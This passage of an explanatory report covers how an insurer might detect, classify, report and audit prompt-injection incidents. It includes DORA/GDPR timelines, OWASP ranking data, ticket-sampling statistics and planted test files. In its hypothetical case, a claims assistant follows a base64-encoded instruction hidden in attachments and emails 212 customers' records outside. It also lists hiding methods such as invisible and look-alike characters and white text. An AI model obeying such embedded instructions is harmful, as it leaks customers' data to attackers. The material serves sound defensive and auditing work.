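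| Route | Attachments to the public claims address |
| Encoding | Base64 |
| Effect | Data breach; the assistant emailed the records of 212 customers to an outside address |
| Data and likely consequences | Policy records; possible fraud or scam messages that quote real policy details |
| Response | Email permission revoked at 10:16; limits on lookups and recipients in place by 16:30 |
| Evidence and gaps | Original files, full inputs, outputs and tool calls saved; attacker unknown |
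| Contact | Data protection officer, with a deputy |
| Linked records | Data ticket, security ticket and reports to other bodies |

The route and encoding fields are particularly useful to other organisations because they provide details to search for. If a warning mentions base64 in repair estimates and the address in the decoded text, a rival insurer can search its mailboxes the same day, which it couldn't do if told only that attackers are using prompt injection. The cause field should state how certain the investigators are, because the first report may go out before they have read the logs.

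If the insurer pastes the payload into the body of a report and the recipient uses an AI assistant to summarise incoming mail, the report could deliver the attack again. The insurer should put the payload in a separate, clearly labelled file and agree with the recipient how to open it. Encoding the payload is not enough, since a model may decode it. The insurer should also remove customers' details before sharing anything with suppliers or other companies that don't need them.

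### The insurer's reporting calendar

The hypothetical timeline below assumes that the insurer is in the EU, is subject to DORA and has no shares listed in the United States. The theft happens on Tuesday 1 December 2026. In the first version, the insurer follows its runbook and compliance staff classify the incident as major at noon.

In the second version, the data team dismisses the files as garbled text. Six weeks later, on Tuesday 12 January 2027, a customer forwards a scam message that quotes their policy. At 15:00 an analyst finds the assistant's emails to the outside address, and at 17:00 compliance staff classify the incident as major. Both versions assume that the insurer sends each DORA report at its deadline.

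| Step | Recognised as prompt injection | Closed as garbled text |
|---|---|---|
| Records leave | 1 December, 10:00–10:05 | 1 December, 10:00–10:05 |
| Insurer becomes aware | 1 December, 10:14 | 12 January, 15:00 |
| First DORA notice due | 1 December, 16:00 | 12 January, 21:00 |
| GDPR notice due | 4 December, 10:14 | 15 January, 15:00 |
| Intermediate DORA report due | 4 December, 16:00 | 15 January, 21:00 |
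| Final DORA report due | 4 January | 15 February |

Under the proposed 96-hour deadline, the GDPR notice in the first version would be due at 10:14 on Saturday 5 December. The extra day would be welcome, but the insurer knows the number of customers and the cause by lunchtime on the first day.

The insurer may need to tell the 212 customers much sooner than the table suggests. If the lawyers conclude that the theft creates a high risk for the customers, which is likely if the records include medical information, the insurer must tell them without undue delay. It doesn't have to wait for the authority's reply. In the second version, the attacker has had six weeks to use the records before any customer is warned.

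The insurer could meet every deadline in the second column and still have little to report about the cause. Its log keeps full inputs for 30 days, and the payloads were deleted on 31 December because nobody had declared an incident, which would have suspended deletion. The activity records still list the lookups and emails, so the insurer can tell the authority that 212 customers were affected. But it may have to enter the cause as "suspected" unless the original attachments survive on the mail server.

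## Checking how many incidents are misclassified

In the second version of the insurer's hypothetical reporting calendar, staff discover the theft only because a customer forwards a scam message. If the attacker had never used the stolen records, the case could have stayed among the data team's closed tickets permanently. An organisation that wants to know how many attacks it has misfiled has to search for them, and the gap between OWASP's ranking of prompt injection and the recorded incidents is a reason to do so.

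### The gap in OWASP's figures

OWASP used to rank these risks by practitioners' votes alone. In the August 2026 edition, the vote counted for 75% of the ranking and data on past incidents for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The project's leaders limited the data's share because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to outweigh practitioners' votes. Prompt injection came first in both the vote and the final list. It came twelfth on incident data alone, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), an account by one of the project's leads. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data.

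OWASP collected 7,714 records from four sources. Three are catalogues of software flaws: CVE, GitHub's security advisories and OSV, which covers open-source software. The fourth, AIAAIC, collects AI incidents and controversies. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP built classifiers to sort the records and found that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Excluding the other 1,075 (14%) may have removed prompt injections more often than other cases, since an analyst usually needs the exact input to recognise one, and short reports tend to omit it.

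OWASP (2026) calls the records "real-world incidents", but catalogues of flaws also list weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited, such as EchoLeak. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a similar public dataset by a developer using the name emmanuelgjr, lists research demonstrations and published flaws as incidents alongside real attacks. It also has an entry for each test in garak, a tool that scans models for weaknesses. There is no evidence that OWASP used the same rules, but a ranking could change a great deal depending on which of these entries are counted as incidents.

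Automatic labelling adds some error. MIT uses an LLM to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and says this classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT still expects some wrong labels and warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. ReversingLabs gives no comparable figure for OWASP's classifiers.

The way OWASP combined the vote with the data also matters. If it had simply averaged the two ranks, prompt injection would have scored

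0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75,

and any risk that came second on both measures would have scored 2 and beaten it. OWASP may have averaged underlying scores instead, or its leaders may have made allowances. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests the latter, since it gives OWASP's belief in strong defences as the main reason that prompt injection kept first place.

RockCyber measures the agreement between vote and record with Cohen's kappa:

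κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from no real agreement to a moderate amount. RockCyber also puts the expert survey at roughly 29 practitioners, whereas Help Net Security describes hundreds voting. The two figures may refer to different groups, but a ranking by 29 people would deserve much less confidence than one by hundreds.

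### Four explanations

OWASP's explanation that good defences keep the count low is partly plausible. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, "you've turned a breach into a log entry", and few log entries reach a public database. However, three of OWASP's four sources list flaws in products, and a bank that blocks every attack on its own chatbot does not remove any flaws from those lists.

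SQL injection has also persisted despite defenders' hard work. In Edgescan's *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection*, the security company's founder says it is still the number one critical web vulnerability after nearly three decades. Incident counts would be just as low if nobody had noticed the attacks, so Invicti overstates the evidence when it writes that low counts "mean the defenses are working".

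Another possibility is that the records describe what an attack did and omit how it began. The official notice about Cline, for example, left the cause blank. According to Respan, OWASP's category of excessive agency covers damaging actions by an AI system "regardless of what caused the model to misbehave". An injection that makes an agent delete files could easily be put in that category, particularly if the classifier assigns one label per record. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its separate list for agents.

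RockCyber adds that CVE, which records flaws in particular products, undercounts prompt injection. This explanation has the best support of the four, although nobody has published a count of the records it affects.

Attacks may also go undetected. RockCyber points out that monitoring software usually looks for errors, retries and malformed output, while a model following a planted instruction gives a fluent, confident answer. That makes missed attacks likely but doesn't show how many there are.

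Finally, practitioners may overrate the risk of prompt injection because the attack is famous and some of them sell defences against it. But they voted on which risks matter most, not how often each one occurs, so a high rank and a low count can both be right. Edgescan's penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a client's systems, offer a separate check. In its 2025 data, prompt injection was among the ten most common critical and high-severity findings on internal company systems. This suggests that the weakness is widespread, though Edgescan sells such tests and its findings don't show how often attackers exploit the weakness.

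These explanations can all be partly true, and different evidence would test each:

| Explanation | Evidence needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Logs of attempts and followed injections from systems with strong and weak defences | Similar numbers of attempts, but far fewer successes where defences are strong |
| Records give the effect and not the cause | A random sample of OWASP's records, relabelled with separate fields for cause and effect | Many cases under other headings that began with an injection |
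| Attacks go undetected | Searches of old logs and closed tickets, plus planted tests | Injections that nobody had recorded |
| Practitioners overrate the risk | All of the above | Few attempts and few successes, even where detection is good |

OWASP's data cannot settle the question because nobody knows how many systems were exposed or how many attempted attacks they received, so there is no success rate to compare. Relabelling the records would not reveal unreported attacks. RockCyber advises organisations to give their own exposure data more weight than any published ranking, and they can collect some of that data from their closed tickets.

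### The ticket audit

Suppose that over the past year the insurer's data team closed 2,400 data-quality tickets about files the claims assistant had read. At 60 garbled files a day, that is about nine files per ticket. The security team's register holds 20 prompt injection incidents for the same year. The audit then has five steps:

1. The auditor lists all 2,400 tickets and checks that none is already linked to an incident in the register.
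2. Software picks 300 at random. Staff should not choose, because they would probably pick the tickets that look suspicious or the ones that are easy to check.
3. An analyst retrieves the original files, decodes them and compares the assistant's tool calls with what each claim required.
4. A second analyst reviews the same tickets without seeing the first analyst's answers, and the incident commander settles any disagreements.
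5. The auditor counts cases by the rule the register uses, so attempts go into a separate count.

If a review takes 10 minutes, each analyst needs 50 hours. Software could scan all 2,400 tickets much faster, but it would find only what it was built to detect. The manual sample should therefore include tickets that the software does not flag.

Suppose the analysts find 6 injections that should have been incidents. The estimate for all the tickets is

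2,400 × (6 ÷ 300) = 48.

A different random sample might have contained 3 or 10 cases, so the auditor also needs a range. The usual exact method finds the lowest and highest true rates that could reasonably produce 6 cases in 300. At the lowest rate, the chance of finding 6 or more is 2.5%, and at the highest, the chance of finding 6 or fewer is 2.5%. Those rates are about 0.74% and 4.3%, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 103 hidden cases.

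The share of cases that the register captured is

20 ÷ (20 + 48) ≈ 29%.

With 18 hidden cases, the register would have captured 53% of the total, and with 103 it would have captured 16%. The audit is too imprecise to justify giving the board 29% as an exact figure, but it shows that the register probably missed a large part of the total.

The auditor should not read much into small changes. If they find 3 cases in next year's sample instead of 6, the estimate falls to 24, with an interval of about 5 to 69. This overlaps heavily with the earlier range, so the improvement could be luck. Even if they find no cases in the sample, there could still be up to about 24 undetected ones, by the same formula used to interpret 300 failed replays.

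The team immediately opens an incident for each case the analysts find, assigns it a severity tier and calls the lawyers. The team can then search the remaining tickets for the same sender, encoding or wording. Cases from that search belong in the register but not in the estimate, because they aren't part of the random sample.

### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation assumes that the analysts could check all 300 tickets. Before the insurer adopted its decode-and-rescan rule, engineers often saved repaired files over the originals. Suppose that 120 of the 300 originals are gone. If the auditor counts those tickets as clean, the estimate stays at 48. If the auditor leaves them out, the rate is 6 in 180 and the estimate rises to

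2,400 × (6 ÷ 180) = 80.

Even 80 may be too low, because the estimate leaves out the missing tickets, which probably differ from the rest. Engineers were most likely to overwrite files that contained long strings of unreadable text, and those files are also the most likely to contain an encoded payload. The auditor should report the number of missing originals beside the estimate.

The insurer can recover some of the evidence. Its mail server may still have the attachments, and its activity log still lists the tool calls. An unexplained lookup soon after the assistant read a file is a good reason to treat the ticket as a suspected injection. A lack of unusual tool calls is weaker evidence against one, because an injection can change a summary without using a tool.

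Analysts also miss some injections. If they recognise only 80% of those in the sample, the 6 they found represent about 7.5, and the original estimate rises from 48 to 60. The auditor can measure the recognition rate by adding a few invented tickets with known payloads to the sample and removing them before calculating the result.

The audit also covers only files that looked faulty, so the register's share of all injections is probably below 29%. Random sampling would be unlikely to find injections in files that looked normal. The assistant reads about 1.1 million attachments a year, and if 50 of them contained unnoticed injections, a random sample of 300 would have about a 1.4% chance of finding one. Searching the activity log for unexplained lookups and emails is a better use of the analysts' time.

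### Planted test files

An audit shows how staff handled past cases, but it can take a year to show whether a new process works. The insurer can find out within days by sending itself a harmless encoded file and following it through the system.

The test file might be a repair estimate for an invented customer, with a base64-encoded instruction to add the word "heron" to the acknowledgement. The tester emails it from a test mailbox, which also receives any reply, so no claimant is affected. The tester records the file's exact text, when it was sent and a date for removing every copy. The data engineers and SOC analysts on duty don't know about the test, but the incident commander does and can stop it before staff notify a regulator or switch off the whole assistant.

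The tester then records which queue the file reached, how long a security analyst took to see it, who declared an incident and whether the original survived. Four invented results show why one test is not enough:

| Test file | Queue | Time until an analyst saw it | Who declared an incident | Original saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 in a repair estimate | Security | 12 minutes | SOC analyst | Yes |
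| Invisible characters in a medical letter | Data quality | 26 hours | SOC analyst, after a data engineer raised it | Yes |
| Look-alike characters in a claim form | Data quality | Never | Nobody | No |
| White text in a tidy invoice | None | Never | Nobody | On the mail server only |

The base64 file followed the intended route. The medical letter reached security only because an engineer was alert, so the software needs a better check for invisible characters. With the claim form, the software did not recognise the look-alike characters, and somebody overwrote the original. Only a separate scan for hidden text could have caught the invoice.

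The tester should also record whether the assistant followed the instruction. If the assistant ignored it, the test still checks the ticket route, but not whether staff notice a change in the assistant's behaviour. To check that, the tester can add an unexplained tool call to an isolated copy of the log, as if the assistant had followed the instruction.

A monthly test gives only 12 results a year. If 9 of the 12 files reach security, the success rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. So the tests are better for finding specific faults than for showing that one year was better than another. The insurer should also include some files that are merely damaged, to see whether staff have started sending everything to security to be safe.

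Staff will hide mistakes if managers use the tests to punish them. If a data engineer repaired the file as the form required, managers should treat the mistake as a fault in the form.

### Measures that do not reward low counts

If the insurer's board sets a target for fewer prompt injection incidents, the easiest way to meet it is to call more of them garbled text. A target for closing tickets quickly causes a similar problem, since an engineer can delete an unreadable string much faster than an analyst can decode it. Better measures reward staff for finding attacks and limiting the damage:

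| Measure | What it encourages | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimated cases already in the register | Correct filing | The interval is wide, and missing originals make the share look too high |
| Share of planted files that reach security, and the time taken | A working route between the teams | Staff may learn to recognise the test files |
| Share of garbled-text tickets with the original saved | Preserving evidence | A saved file is useless if nobody checks it |
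| Time from a payload's arrival to its detection | Noticing attacks early | It leaves out attacks that nobody detects |
| Customer records exposed through followed injections | Limiting the assistant's reach | One large theft can dominate a year |

Any of these measures can become misleading if a bonus depends on it. A team could raise the first by recording every odd file as an injection, so the insurer should also check a sample of recorded incidents and report how many a reviewer confirms. The ratio of followed injections to attempts needs particular care because it falls when a better filter detects more attempts, even if the number of successful attacks stays the same.

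The insurer should expect its incident count to rise after it introduces the new type. The recorded number is

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share recorded.

Suppose 68 incidents occurred in the year before the change, and the register held 20 of them. The next year, better limits on the assistant's tools reduce the number of incidents to 50, and better filing raises the share recorded to 80%. The register then holds 40 incidents, twice as many as the year before, even though the actual number fell by about a quarter.

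Before the first new report arrives, the security team should explain to the board that the count of prompt injection incidents is likely to rise because staff are classifying them more accurately. If the count doubles without warning, the board could reasonably conclude that the programme has failed, and may press staff to bring the number down. If the count does not rise, the team should check whether staff are using the new type. A fall in attacks could have offset the better classification, but that is unlikely.

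The rise should level off once the share recorded becomes stable. A later increase is more likely to mean more attacks, or a new detector that finds attacks the old one missed, so the report should mark the dates when definitions and detectors changed. Labels copied from outside lists also need a version number. Respan notes that OWASP's code LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, so a chart of LLM06 incidents across both years would mix two different risks.

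Cases found in the audit should appear under the year of the attack, with a note of when the team found them. Otherwise, the 6 old injections from the sample would make the current year look worse, and managers would have a reason to cancel the next audit.
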